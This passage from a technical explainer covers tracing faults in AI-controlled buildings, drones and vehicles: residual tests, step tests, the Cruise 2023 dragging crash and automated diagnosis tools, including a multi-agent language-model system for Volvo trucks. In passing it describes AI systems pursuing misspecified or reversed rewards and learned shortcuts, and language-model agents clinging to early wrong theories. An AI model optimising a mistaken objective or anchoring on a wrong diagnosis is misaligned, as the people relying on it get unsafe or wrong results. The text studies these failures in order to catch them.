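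Waymo's recall would fall under ISO 26262 if the priority or the prediction code departed from the design, and under ISO 21448 if both were as intended. If a company assigns the two standards to separate teams, each team could therefore wait for the other to act. A mistake like OpenAI's reversed reward would also be hard to classify at a car company, because it would be in the training program and not in the car. However, ISO 26262 requires manufacturers to consider whether their software tools could introduce faults, and a training program can reasonably count as such a tool.

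### Whether the distinction holds for learned systems

There is a serious argument for dropping the distinction between a bug and a misspecified objective when the controller is a trained network. No line of code in the network specifies when to open a valve or pull away from a bus. Its behaviour comes from the training data, the reward and the training method. On this argument, a false prediction, a wrong aim and a bad reward are all cases of training that produced the wrong behaviour, and engineers respond to each by changing something and training again.

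Whether a behaviour counts as a bug also depends on which specification the investigator uses. For a driving system, any illegal manoeuvre is a bug if the specification is "drive safely and obey the law", but not if the specification is whatever the training program rewards and the network scores well on it.

Whether a behaviour counts as a fault depends on the specification used to judge it, and this is true of ordinary software too. Investigators should therefore name the specification before making a diagnosis. A Waymo car that passes a stopped school bus violates Texas law, whatever the reason, but it may have done exactly what the engineers asked for. A report can include both findings if it states which specification each one uses.

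The point about retraining is weaker, because engineers have to know what to change before they train again. If a model predicts the wrong effect for a heater, it needs records in which somebody varied the heating on purpose. Those records would not help a controller that gives comfort too little weight. A more accurate model might make that controller worse, since it could find more ways to save energy by making occupants less comfortable. The policy that ran past the coin needed training levels with the coin in new places, while the model with the reversed reward needed one corrected line of code. Without that correction, more training would have moved the model in the wrong direction.

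Faults are harder to locate precisely in a single network that turns camera images directly into steering, because it may have no separate prediction to compare with the outcome and no explicit score for the manoeuvre it rejected. An investigator can still find out which part of the training to change. For example, a driving policy might have learned by imitating the traffic in Austin on 12 January, when five other vehicles passed the stopped bus. If it passes stopped school buses, it has copied its examples correctly, and more recordings of the same street would only reinforce the behaviour. Its designers would have to remove those examples or add a fixed rule that keeps the car stopped until the bus's stop arm folds back.

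## Tracing a fault from the log to its cause

The four comparisons need a saved log and a known moment at which something went wrong. An investigation usually begins with less, such as a complaint about a cold room or a truck that has stopped on a haul road. The usual order of work is:

1. Make the plant safe and hand control to a simple fallback.
2. Save the logs, the software version and the configuration.
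3. Find the last normal moment and the first abnormal one.
4. Follow the command link by link until it stops having the expected effect.
5. List the causes that could explain the break.
6. Choose a test whose result differs between them.
7. Reproduce the fault.

### Securing the equipment and the evidence

In a building, the fallback is usually the ordinary control rules or a fixed valve position. It should depend on as few of the suspect parts as possible, because a PID controller that reads the same broken thermometer will make the same mistake. Switching everything off is not always safe, as the case of Sol the tomato plant showed. The investigator should note the time of the handover, because later readings no longer reflect the AI's commands.

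A restart often gets equipment working again, but it can destroy evidence of the fault. When UC Davis reset the controls of its cold art room, the room recovered and the suspected power failure was never confirmed. So before restarting, the investigator should copy the logs, the settings, the limits in force and the exact versions of the software and any trained model. Recording the time on each device's clock also helps, because if two clocks differ by 30 seconds, the combined log can list an effect before its cause.

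Seegers and colleagues describe how to narrow down the time of a fault in Volvo's driverless trucks. Starting from the rough time in the report, they search the recording for the last moment of normal operation and the first error, and convert both times to one clock. They then list the state of every subsystem at both moments and compare the lists to see what changed. They also arrange the messages and unusual signals from around those moments in a single timeline.

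The first error message may come well after the first abnormal event. A pump can stop ten minutes before the air is cold enough to trigger an alarm, so the investigator should read back through the log until every reading is normal. The timeline should also continue until the equipment is at rest, in case a second fault follows the first.

### Following one command

Suppose an air-handling unit normally supplies air at 18 °C. The policy commands the heating valve to 80% and the valve's feedback signal reads 80%, but the supply air falls to 12 °C. The policy commanded heat and the command reached the valve, so the fault is probably downstream of the valve. This assumes that the feedback measures the valve's actual position. Some devices merely send the command back. Others measure the position of the motor, which can be at 80% while the valve stays shut because the connection between them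 has slipped.

Drone operators make a similar comparison. ArduPilot, a free autopilot program, logs the desired roll angle, which the controller sets, and the actual one. *Diagnosing Problems Using Logs*, an ArduPilot guide, explains how to read the two curves after a crash. If the desired angle stays level while the actual one suddenly departs from it, a motor or propeller has probably failed. If the desired angle swings wildly and the actual one follows, the hardware carried out a bad command, and the investigator should look at the software and its inputs. But the "actual" angle is itself an estimate, so the curves can agree even when it is wrong. On the Hitomi satellite, they would probably have agreed for hours while the satellite was turning.

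Before taking the heating unit apart, the investigator should check the temperature of the air entering the coil. If it is 12 °C, the same as the supply air, and the chilled-water valve is shut, the coil is adding no heat. If it has dropped from 12 to 6 °C, the coil is still adding 6 °C, and the likely cause is a damper that lets in too much outdoor air.

Suppose the entering air is at 12 °C. Four causes remain, and three observations separate them:

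| Cause | Second thermometer in the supply air | Main hot-water pipe | Valve stem when the command changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reads too low | 18 °C | Hot | Moves |
| No hot water | 12 °C | Cold | Moves |
| Valve disconnected from its motor | 12 °C | Hot | Stays still |
| Blocked coil | 12 °C | Hot | Moves |

The check with the second thermometer should come first, because it shows whether the fault is real. The pipe temperature then shows whether the problem is in the water supply or further along, in the valve or the coil. Watching the valve stem shows which of those two is at fault. Raising the command to 100% would be a poor test, because the air would stay cold whether the fault was in the water supply, the valve or the coil.

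Checking whether a neighbouring unit on the same pipe still heats can replace one of these measurements, because if it does, the hot-water supply is fine. This check is an example of Kepner-Tregoe analysis, one of the methods Seegers and colleagues use. The analysis compares where and when a problem occurred with where and when it could have occurred but didn't. The water supply is worth checking early. *Using Big Data & PID Controllers to Automatically Detect Faulty HVAC Units* (Browning, 2020) lists poor upstream flow or temperature among the possible causes of trouble in the units of a London building, where researchers logged command and feedback signals for 731 of them.

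Engineers can list the possible causes systematically by drawing a fault tree, with the symptom at the top and the events that could produce it below. They join events, such as a cold pipe and a blocked coil, with OR if any one of them is enough to cause the symptom, and use AND if the symptom requires all of the events.

### Residuals and thresholds

An investigator can look at a temperature curve and see that something is wrong, but software needs a rule. The residual defined earlier provides one:

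$$r(t) = y(t) - \hat{y}(t), \qquad \text{report a fault if } |r(t)| > \tau$$

Here $y$ is the measured value, $\hat{y}$ is the predicted value, and $\tau$ is the threshold. In the heating example, the model predicts 18 °C and the sensor reads 12 °C, so the residual is −6 °C.

The threshold depends on the noise. Suppose a healthy unit's residual follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. A threshold of 1.5 °C, three standard deviations, gives a false alarm about once in 370 readings. With a reading every five minutes, that is about five false alarms a week. Requiring two large residuals in a row cuts this to roughly one in 16 months and delays the alarm by only five minutes. The 16-month figure holds only if successive errors are independent, and in buildings they often aren't, because an hour of unexpected sunshine affects a dozen readings.

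One residual can reveal a fault without showing where it is. To locate it, engineers look at which of several residuals are large. Fernandez, Cho and colleagues (2009), in *Self-Correcting HVAC Controls Project Final Report*, tested this at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Their air-handling unit mixed outdoor air with air returning from the room, and had a temperature sensor in each of the two streams and another in the mixture. The share of outdoor air in the mixture follows from the three temperatures:

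$$f = \frac{T_{mixed} - T_{return}}{T_{outdoor} - T_{return}}$$

With outdoor air at 50 °F, return air at 65 °F and the mixture at 60.5 °F, outdoor air makes up 30% of the mixture, which was about normal for the damper's usual position. If the return sensor reads 8 °F (4.4 °C) too high, the calculated share rises to 54%. When the team added this error in similar conditions, the software calculated 53%, above its upper limit of 43%, and reported a fault. But an error in any of the three sensors could have produced a wrong share.

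The software then moved the damper. With the outdoor damper closed, the mixture should be as warm as the return air. With it fully open, the mixture should be as warm as the outdoor air. The two differences form a pattern:

| Faulty sensor | Mixed minus return, damper closed | Mixed minus outdoor, damper open |
|---|---|---|
| Return air | Large | Near zero |
| Outdoor air | Near zero | Large |
| Mixed air | Large | Large |

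The first difference was large and the second small, so the return sensor was at fault. The software estimated the sensor's error at 9 °F instead of 8 °F and corrected for it. The process took about an hour.

Other tests went less well. In 13 runs with a faulty temperature sensor, the software correctly identified the fault in five, missed it in six and identified the wrong sensor in two. Fernandez and colleagues attribute wrong diagnoses mainly to leaking dampers. About 10% of the air still came through a damper that was supposed to be shut. In one of the two wrong diagnoses, the outdoor air was at about 50 °F and the return air at about 72 °F. With the outdoor damper fully open, a return-air leak of this size would have warmed the mixture to about 52 °F. The second difference would then also look large, and the pattern would point to the mixed-air sensor when the return sensor was at fault.

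Stricter thresholds helped only partly. The software missed a 3 °F error when the tolerance for each sensor was 2 °F. With a tolerance of 1 °F, it detected the error in both runs but identified the wrong sensor as faulty in one of them. When outdoor and return air are only 9 °F apart, an error of 2 °F in the mixed-air reading changes the calculated share of outdoor air by 22 percentage points, so the thresholds have to be wide. An investigator who finds no large residual on a mild day should repeat the check on a colder one.

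It is best to work out such patterns before anything breaks. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Final Project Report* (2011) describes a later project on other parts of the same kind of system. The researchers first listed the possible faults, their detectable symptoms and the chain of causes behind them, then wrote 26 correction algorithms. *Self-Correcting Controls for VAV System Faults* (Brambley, Fernandez and colleagues, 2011) reports that the algorithms correctly handled errors in a temperature sensor and a flow meter in most of the cases tested.

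### Step tests

Moving the damper on purpose was a step test. The investigator first has to switch the controller to manual, or it will counteract the change. Ordinary records can make an effect appear to run in the wrong direction, as when the heater seemed to cool the room. In a step test, the investigator decides when the command changes, so the room's temperature can't have caused the change.

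Something else may still happen at the same time, so the investigator should also step back. Suppose the heating command goes from 40% to 60% for ten minutes, then returns to 40% for ten minutes, while the outdoor air is steadily getting warmer. If the step changes the supply air by $g$ and the weather adds $d$ in each period, the two measured changes are

$$\Delta_{up} = g + d, \qquad \Delta_{down} = -g + d, \qquad \text{so} \quad g = \frac{\Delta_{up} - \Delta_{down}}{2}$$

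If the supply air warms by 0.5 °C in the first period and by 1.5 °C in the second, $g$ is −0.5 °C. This means that more heating makes the air colder, which suggests a sign error. Someone who stopped after the first period would have seen the air get warmer and concluded that the heater worked. The calculation works only if each period is long enough for the air to settle and the weather changes at a steady rate.

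A step can also be too small. The dampers in Fernandez and colleagues' laboratory did not move for signals between 0 and 20%, so a step from 5 to 15% would make these healthy dampers look stuck.

The main risk is that the test pushes a faulty plant further in the wrong direction. Opening an outdoor damper fully in freezing weather can also damage a water coil. Before starting, the investigator should decide at what temperature to stop the test, how long it may run and who will restore the old setting. On a drone, the investigator should run the test on the ground with the propellers removed.

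Software can run such tests too. *Automated Proactive Fault Isolation* (Katipamula and Brambley, 2007) sets out the detailed logic for heating and cooling valves. A person steps in only when a part has failed outright or needs replacing. Slides from the U.S. Department of Energy (2023) show a field test on a controller that kept oscillating. The software sent the controller new settings only after a second successful active test.

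### Reproducing the fault

If an explanation is right, introducing the suspected cause should bring the symptom back. The safest way to do this is in software. Fernandez and colleagues added their errors between a healthy sensor and the controller, so they could remove them at once without touching the equipment. An investigator who suspects that a thermometer reads 5 °C too low can subtract 5 °C from the reading of a healthy unit and see whether the same symptom appears.

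Reproducing a symptom shows that a cause is sufficient to produce it, but other causes may produce the same symptom. In the heating example, an operator could shut off the hot water to a neighbouring unit by hand. The valve would report 80% and the air would be cold, just as in the faulty unit. But a blocked coil and a disconnected valve both stop the water, so this test can't distinguish between them.

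To trace a software fault, the investigator can feed the recorded readings through the version that was running at the time. This works well until the software issues a command that differs from the recorded one. The real plant would have responded differently to that command, so the rest of the recording no longer applies and the investigator needs a simulator.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

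On 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while pulling over. Cruise commissioned two investigations and filed the reports with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). The engineering firm Exponent examined the car, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company knew and told the authorities. Stanford CIS (2024) points out that Exponent has a reputation for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two reports into one timeline and is more critical of the car.

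The car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side when their light turned green. A pedestrian was crossing ahead of them against her signal. She passed through the car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds before or after the car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | She crosses the car's lane while the car speeds up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
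| −4.8 | The car's predicted paths for her and the Nissan are consistent with a collision |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The car's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again to pull over |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers another stop |
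| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The timeline contains two separate problems, the collision and the movement after it. Before the collision, the sensors worked and the software correctly identified and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan. The planner checked whether either would enter the car's path, but not whether they might hit each other. After the Nissan hit her, the software began to lose track of her. It braked only when it detected something in the road ahead.

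Exponent calculated that a brake command 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided contact. It also concluded that the car might have hit the pedestrian even if it had reacted when the Nissan hit her. These findings are hard to reconcile, because the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before that deadline. Exponent's view that a human driver would probably have hit her too is more plausible, since it allows two to three seconds for a person to react to an unexpected danger at night. Koopman objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison, from a highly capable robot to an immature one to a reasonable human driver.

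For the dragging, the last normal moment is the stop at 1.78 seconds. The following links led from there to the second movement, or ended it:

- The collision detector worked and registered an impact.
- The estimate of where the impact had occurred failed. It relied on the pedestrian's tracked position just before the collision, when only her raised leg was visible to the laser sensors. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.
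- The response rule ran as written. It prescribed a stop in the outermost lane after this side impact, whereas a frontal one would have led to an emergency stop.
- The map failed. The car was already in the outermost lane, but somebody had mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the position.
- The motor, steering and brakes carried out the commands.
- The cameras worked. One showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them.
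- The check on the wheels worked. The left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and this triggered the final stop.

A fault tree would join the wrong impact location and the wrong map with an AND gate, since by Exponent's account the car moved because it had to reach the outermost lane and did not recognise that it was already there. The last check ended the dragging, although the software had not recognised that a person was under the car. Koopman notes that without that check the pull-over could have continued for up to 100 feet.

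Exponent rules out a failure to identify the pedestrian as the reason the car drove on. According to the log, the software last identified her correctly 0.3 seconds before impact, but after a collision it treats every object that isn't a vehicle as a pedestrian. If it had identified her perfectly but placed her beside the car, the car would still have pulled over.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, though it counts the mislabelled lane edge in the map as a contributing factor. Koopman describes the wider problem as "functional insufficiencies", the kind of hazard that ISO 21448 covers. He also criticises the design choice to let the car move again one-twentieth of a second after stopping. No remote assistant could have looked at the scene in that time, and he argues that a short wait would have been justified even if the car blocked traffic.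 Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would have stopped to investigate.

### What Cruise's staff saw

Remote assistants in Arizona were connected to the car within seconds. Fortune (2024) reports that the car had already begun to pull over when a three-second video reached them, and that the internal investigation could not establish exactly what they saw. Koopman believes they knew about the dragging almost at once. The evidence is notes from interviews that a Cruise employee conducted more than a week later. One assistant recalled seeing the pedestrian on the bonnet and hearing bumps, and another recalled seeing the car pull over. Neither statement proves that they knew she was under the car. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers never managed to interview either assistant.

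The video that shaped the company's response was 14 seconds long and ended before the car pulled over. It showed the Nissan hitting the pedestrian first, which early press reports had left out. Senior staff concentrated on correcting those reports. Shortly after midnight, the communications team drafted a statement that the car had stopped completely right after the impact. At 3:45 a.m., an engineer discovered in data from the remote-assistance centre that the car had moved again. The full 45-second video had been ready since 2:14 a.m., but the system didn't notify staff until 6:28, after processing all the other data from the car.

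Cruise had a written plan for serious incidents, but at least one employee told the lawyers that staff abandoned it because it took too much manual work. Koopman adds that the reports mention no methodical effort to preserve the car's configuration and communication logs, beyond downloading data from the vehicle.

In meetings with regulators on 3 October, Cruise's staff played or tried to play the full video but did not mention the dragging. A poor internet connection disrupted several of the showings. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that the staff meant to mislead anyone, but Koopman points out that two senior employees approved a draft report to NHTSA that left out the dragging.

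California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company recalled 950 vehicles in November. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), the chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs and Cruise laid off 24% of its employees. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) cites a news report that the company paid the pedestrian more than $8 million. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

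### Human error in diagnosis

The explanation Cruise's managers settled on was true but covered only the first of the two problems. Investigators easily stop at an explanation that fits the part of the record they have seen. Seegers and colleagues guard against this by separating the reporter's theory from the description of a truck's symptoms. They still use the theory, because experienced operators sometimes notice things that are not obvious in the logs. One analyst (in their case a language model) looks for evidence for and against the theory, while the others work without knowing it. In one incident, a single AI agent followed a misleading theory from the report. In another, only the analyst that had been given the reporter's theory found a fully correct explanation.

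A human team can do the same by asking one colleague to test the operator's explanation and another to work from the log alone. Before each test, it also helps to write down which result would rule out the favoured cause.

Sometimes the operator misunderstands what the automation is doing. The psychologists Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied this in airline cockpits. *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995) explains that automated systems have many modes and can change between them without a direct command. Pilots may then misunderstand what the system is doing until the aircraft does something unexpected, an event researchers call an automation surprise.

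The 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg is a well-known example of a failure in which checking the autopilot and the crew's input separately would have found nothing wrong with either. Investigators thought the crew had probably meant to select a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but in the active mode the same entry commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, about four times as fast.

A building's chiller plant can also behave unexpectedly when it returns to its ordinary rules because the AI agent has no permitted command. An investigator should therefore find out which controller was in charge, and in which mode, before comparing its commands with the outcome. The log should record the time and cause of every mode change, and the operator's display should show the change as it happens.

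### What government guidance asks of operators

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and networks that control physical equipment, for example in power stations and waterworks. The voluntary guidance recommends that operators understand how AI can fail, consider whether a task needs it, set clear responsibilities, test the AI, and keep it under human oversight with a safe way to fail.

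Several of its recommendations apply directly to diagnosis. Staff should keep the skills to run the plant manually, which they may lose if they rely on AI for years. Operators should monitor the AI's inputs and outputs, include AI failures in their incident response plans, and be able to bypass the AI or switch it off without stopping essential work. The agencies strongly advise against letting language models make safety decisions in such plants.

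The guidance leaves each operator to decide details such as how large a residual should trigger a handover and how long to keep the logs. An operator can find gaps with a drill on an ordinary working day. The staff switch off the AI, run the plant on the fallback for an hour, and then try to retrieve the commands, readings, software version and settings from the hour before.

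## Automated diagnosis tools and how well they work

Tracing a fault by hand from the log to its cause takes an engineer a lot of time, so researchers have built programs that automate parts of the work. How much these programs help depends partly on which faults occur in practice.

### The faults these tools have to find

Garcia, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs*, examined bugs that developers had fixed by mid-2019 in two open-source driving systems, Autoware and Baidu's Apollo. They counted 499 bugs, some twice because they fitted two categories. Incorrectly implemented algorithms caused 28% and wrong configurations 27%. More than half of the configuration faults only stopped the software from compiling.

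Of the 499 bugs, 140 (28%) directly affected how the car drove, most often its speed, its planned path or its position in the lane. Ninety of the 140 were in the planning software. Half of the 140 came from faulty algorithms and only five from faulty configurations. Correcting an algorithm was laborious, taking 104 lines of code on average.

The share of driving faults is 41% for Apollo and 16% for Autoware. Garcia and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean Apollo drives worse, because its developers may have looked harder for such faults.

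*ROBUST* (Timperley, van der Hoorn and colleagues, 2024) collected 221 bugs from seven projects that use the Robot Operating System (ROS), a free framework in which a robot's programs exchange messages. A bug could belong to several categories. General programming mistakes were involved in 56% of the bugs, faults in building and installing the software in 35%, failures to update code after changes elsewhere in 17%, and wrong run-time settings in 13%. In 9%, the bug concerned the robot's model of itself or the world, such as confusing degrees with radians.

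Of these bugs, 118 caused failures while the software was running and 38 when it started. At most about 70% could therefore have made a robot move wrongly, and the true share is lower because some of the runtime failures only crashed a program. Some bugs left few traces; for example, ROS may silently supply a default value when a program requests a setting under a misspelt name. Over half of the repairs changed 12 lines or fewer, and 64% changed a single file, although the failures typically involved several components.

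Both collections describe old software, but there are newer counts. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) covers 1,331 bug fixes in Apollo and Autoware, which commonly change path planning, data flow or configuration. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (2025) identifies 364 faults in how robot programs interact with each other, their hardware and their surroundings. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) cites a count of 235 bugs in the driver-assistance program OpenPilot, of which 26% concerned planning and control.

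Such counts provide little information about misspecified objectives, because they start from problems that developers recognised as bugs. When Timperley and colleagues were unsure whether to count a problem, they asked whether it resulted from a deliberate design decision. Garcia and colleagues have no separate category for a wrong objective or a trained model's false prediction, so they probably listed any they found under algorithms.

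### Replaying an accident with one thing changed

In a simulator, an investigator can repeat an accident, change one thing and see whether it still happens. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *ROCAS*, automated this for self-driving cars. In one of their examples, a car brakes hard in the middle of a roundabout for no visible reason. Their program searches for the cause in four steps:

1. It replays the accident, using the recorded positions of the car and everything around it.
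2. It leaves the car's software alone and changes the surroundings until the accident no longer happens. In the roundabout, removing a red truck is enough, so the truck triggered the braking.
3. It compares the messages that the software modules exchanged with and without the accident, and identifies the module where the trouble started.
4. It puts the truck back and changes that module's settings until the accident no longer happens.

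The car in the roundabout used a neural network to estimate, from a camera image, the probability that it should brake, and it braked whenever the estimate exceeded 0.1. The truck looked a little like a red traffic light, which raised the estimate to about 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the car drives on. If its maximum speed is raised instead, the car still brakes.

The program gives priority to small changes in a few settings. The car must still drive as it originally did until shortly before the accident. Without that condition, the program could prevent every accident by keeping the car parked.

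Apollo has 1,114 settings, and comparing the messages leaves less than a fifth of them to search. Without this comparison, the program found no responsible setting within 12 hours. The program gives each pair of messages a difference between 0 and 1 by averaging the differences between their parts. Suppose a planning message contains a lane number and a list of ten points on the planned path. If the lane number is the same and five of the points differ completely, the difference is (0 + 0.5)/2, or 0.25. Since noise makes even two runs of the same scene differ slightly, the program looks for sudden jumps in this number. It starts at the steering and braking commands and works backwards through modules whose message differences jumped up to three seconds earlier.

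Feng and colleagues tested the tool on 144 simulated accidents of 12 types, taken from earlier research that had confirmed the causes. The tool found the responsible setting for ten types. The other two types, which account for seven accidents, happened because the software lacked a function, such as avoiding a car that approaches from the side. Three types make up 116 of the 144 accidents, so the test is less varied than the number of types suggests.

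Changing a setting can prevent an accident without fixing its cause. In another type of failure, a car stopped for a traffic light that did not apply to it. The program prevented this by raising the braking threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, but with that threshold the car might drive through a real red light when the network's estimate is 0.8. The underlying fault is a learned-model error, the network's false estimate, which the new threshold does not correct.

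Feng and colleagues also found that the changed settings did better than the old ones on 200 slightly altered versions of the original runs. But slight variations on these accidents may include few situations where braking is right. The researchers don't claim that the program repairs anything, and they expect a person to work out why the setting mattered.

### Finding the wrong decision in a recording

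*ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) analyses the accident recording without rerunning the scene. It first divides the recording into 0.08-second frames and removes stretches where almost nothing relevant is happening, such as driving on an empty road. This shortened the recordings by 62%. According to the paper's introduction, no critical frames were lost, but its results show a loss of about 6%.

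The program then checks the remaining frames against rules drawn from California's driver's handbook and traffic laws. One rule flags any decision to overtake at a junction or on a crosswalk. For each flagged frame, the program uses the rest of the recording to compare the car's plan with what the other road users did next.

It makes this comparison on a graph of distance against time. Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second, so its planned position after $t$ seconds is

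$$s = 10\,t$$

A van will block the stretch from 28 to 32 metres ahead of a car between 2.5 and 3.5 seconds from now. On a graph of distance against time, the van is a rectangle, and the car's line enters it at 2.8 seconds, which means a collision. If the car had predicted that the van would arrive after 4 seconds, its own graph would show the line passing clear of the rectangle. The error would then be in the prediction, because the plan was safe according to it.

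The program checks for five causes in a fixed order:

- The car ignored the other road user.
- It predicted the wrong path for that road user.
- It made a bad decision, such as overtaking when it should have yielded.
- It chose an unsafe speed.
- It failed to follow its own plan, for example because it skidded.

In one recording, the car overtook a vehicle at a junction because it had failed to predict another vehicle's path. By the time it predicted the path correctly, it was travelling at 39 km/h with less than 14 metres, or about 1.3 seconds, left. It then correctly decided to yield but still crashed. An investigator who looked only at that last decision would have missed the earlier prediction error.

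Sun and colleagues ran the program on 110 simulated Apollo accidents and obtained at least one cause for 103 of them. The other seven were minor scrapes. The count overstates the program's success, because "vehicle out of control" is among the causes of all 103. Every accident took place in simulated rain or snow, so skidding doesn't distinguish one from another.

A stricter test used 1,206 accidents from versions of Apollo in which the researchers had planted one of eight faults. The program identified the right cause in 96% of the accidents with a prediction fault and 86% of those with a planning fault. The planted faults were crude, and one made the car ignore every other road user. Sun and colleagues accept that these faults do not reflect real ones, but argue that the resulting accidents are similar.

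### From a drone's flight log to its code

A drone's autopilot is typically a chain of controllers. In a simplified version, the first controller turns the error in position into a target speed, the second turns the error in speed into a target tilt, and the third turns the error in tilt into motor power. MAYDAY, a diagnosis tool from 2020, uses such a chain to trace a crash back to the program code.

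As Feng and colleagues describe it, MAYDAY uses a prebuilt map of how the controllers depend on one another to find where the drone's state departed from what it should have been. It then identifies a suspicious block of instructions in the control program. For example, if the drone tilts as commanded but the commanded tilt is absurd, the search moves up the chain to the code that calculated the command. This automates the comparison of desired and actual roll angle that drone operators make by hand.

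MAYDAY covers faults in a drone's controllers and in the mission commands sent to it. Feng and colleagues point out that it can't identify the exact line of code at fault or a wrong setting. It also depends on detailed knowledge of control programs, so it can't analyse the perception, prediction and planning modules of a self-driving car.

### Several analysts for one truck

All these tools need either a simulator or recordings in a known format. Seegers and colleagues use language models, which can process reports, logs and code together, to analyse the short reports and single recordings from Volvo's driverless trucks.

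The main danger is that the model settles on a theory too soon. Seegers and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Riddell and others examined 48,000 simulated attempts by AI agents to diagnose faults in cloud computing services. Agents rarely abandoned a theory they had formed early or picked up from their instructions, even when later evidence contradicted it. This persistence was among the strongest predictors of a wrong diagnosis. The study did not involve physical equipment, but the Volvo team saw the same problem in early experiments with a single agent.

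Their system uses ordinary programs to pick out the relevant signals from the recording, which more than halved the cost compared with letting each model search for itself. Up to five language-model analysts then work on the same evidence in separate sessions. The first builds a fault tree, the second tries out alternative explanations, the third follows messages through the code, and the fourth looks for recent changes that could have introduced the fault. The fifth runs only if the person who reported the fault offered a theory, which the other analysts don't see.

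Each analyst must list evidence against its own explanation or state that it found none. Another model then rates the combined explanations, and those that several analysts reached independently move up the ranking.

Seegers and colleagues tested the system on 12 past incidents, with the code restored to its state just before the repair. They compared it with a single agent that had the same model and tools. Each could offer three explanations:

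| | Several analysts | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Found the faulty module | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Found the faulty file | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Found the faulty function | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Faulty file in the first explanation | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Median cost per incident | $8.69 | $0.94 |

The larger system's lead is too small to be sure that it is better than the single agent. In three incidents only the larger system found the file, and in one only the single agent did. If the two were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the larger system would occur about 31% of the time. The larger system also had a far bigger budget, so some of its advantage may come from more computation. Even so, $8.69 is little compared with the cost of an engineer's time.

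One incident shows why the team keeps the reporter's theory separate from the reported facts. A truck was supposed to stop at a ramp edge that represented a dangerous drop, but in some runs it drove onto the edge. The reporter noticed that the truck had briefly exceeded its speed limit and blamed the speed control. In fact, the software searched for impassable terrain only below a certain speed. The brief excess switched the search off, so the truck no longer detected the edge. All three of the single agent's explanations followed the reporter's theory. The analyst that built the fault tree had been told about the excess speed but not the theory, and it found the real cause.

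However, no other analyst found this explanation, so the ranking put it third. Agreement between analysts is useful evidence, but relying on it lowers the rank of a correct explanation that only one analyst finds.

### Why finding the code is easier than explaining the failure

The two experts, Volvo engineers who knew how each fault had been repaired, rated the larger system's three explanations for each incident. An explanation counted as correct if it would lead an engineer to make the repair in the right place. One expert accepted at least one explanation in nine incidents, and the other did so in four. The stricter expert accepted no explanation that the other had rejected, so they differed mainly in how complete they required an explanation to be.

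A diagnosis system can locate the faulty code by following a wrong signal back to the program that produced it. To explain the failure, it must also establish which conditions and what order of events made that program go wrong. Several false explanations can therefore lead to the same file. In three incidents, the system named a file or module that the repair had changed, but neither expert accepted any of its explanations.

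In a test of rollover protection, a truck was tipping out its load on a ramp when a tilt warning stopped it, as intended. After a remote restart, it finished tipping at the same dangerous angle. The restart had created a new tilt check that reported a safe angle until its timer ran out, which gave the truck enough time to finish. The single agent found the right function, but in its leading explanation it attributed the fault to the angle limits and left out the restart. An engineer who only tightened those limits would probably have left the fault in place.

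Locations are also easier to score, because a program can compare the named files with those that the repair changed, but this comparison can mislead. In one incident, the system named none of the right locations, but both experts accepted its first explanation. The repair had changed 17 files, and comparing file names is of little use for a repair that large.

Two language models used as judges gave different results. One accepted an explanation in five incidents, while the other, which had also written the explanations, did so in nine. Across incidents, the system's own scores had a correlation of only 0.02 with the experts' ratings, so a high score does not mean that an explanation is likely to be correct.

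The timeline of events was more dependable. Each expert found that it at least narrowed the search to the right area in nine of the 12 incidents, including some in which all the explanations were wrong. Neither rated it as misleading, but they already knew the repair, which may have made the timeline look clearer than it would have during an investigation. An engineer who reads the timeline and forms an opinion before looking at the system's explanations is less likely to adopt a wrong theory.

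### Objectives that escape these tools

Each tool depends on a sign that something went wrong. Feng and colleagues' program needs a collision or an emergency stop, while Sun and colleagues' program needs an accident and then a broken traffic rule. MAYDAY needs a departure in the drone's state, and the Volvo system picks out errors and unusual signals. Feng and Seegers use known causes or repairs only to score the answers. The tools can miss a misspecified objective if the system carries it out smoothly.

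Waymo's cars did not crash or brake hard when they pulled away from stopped school buses, so Feng and colleagues' program would have had no accident to prevent. Sun and colleagues' program analyses only accidents and would also need a rule about school buses. Seegers and colleagues acknowledge that their timeline can miss a cause if every value stays within its usual range. That limitation would apply to a heating controller that keeps a valve shut because its designers gave comfort too little weight.

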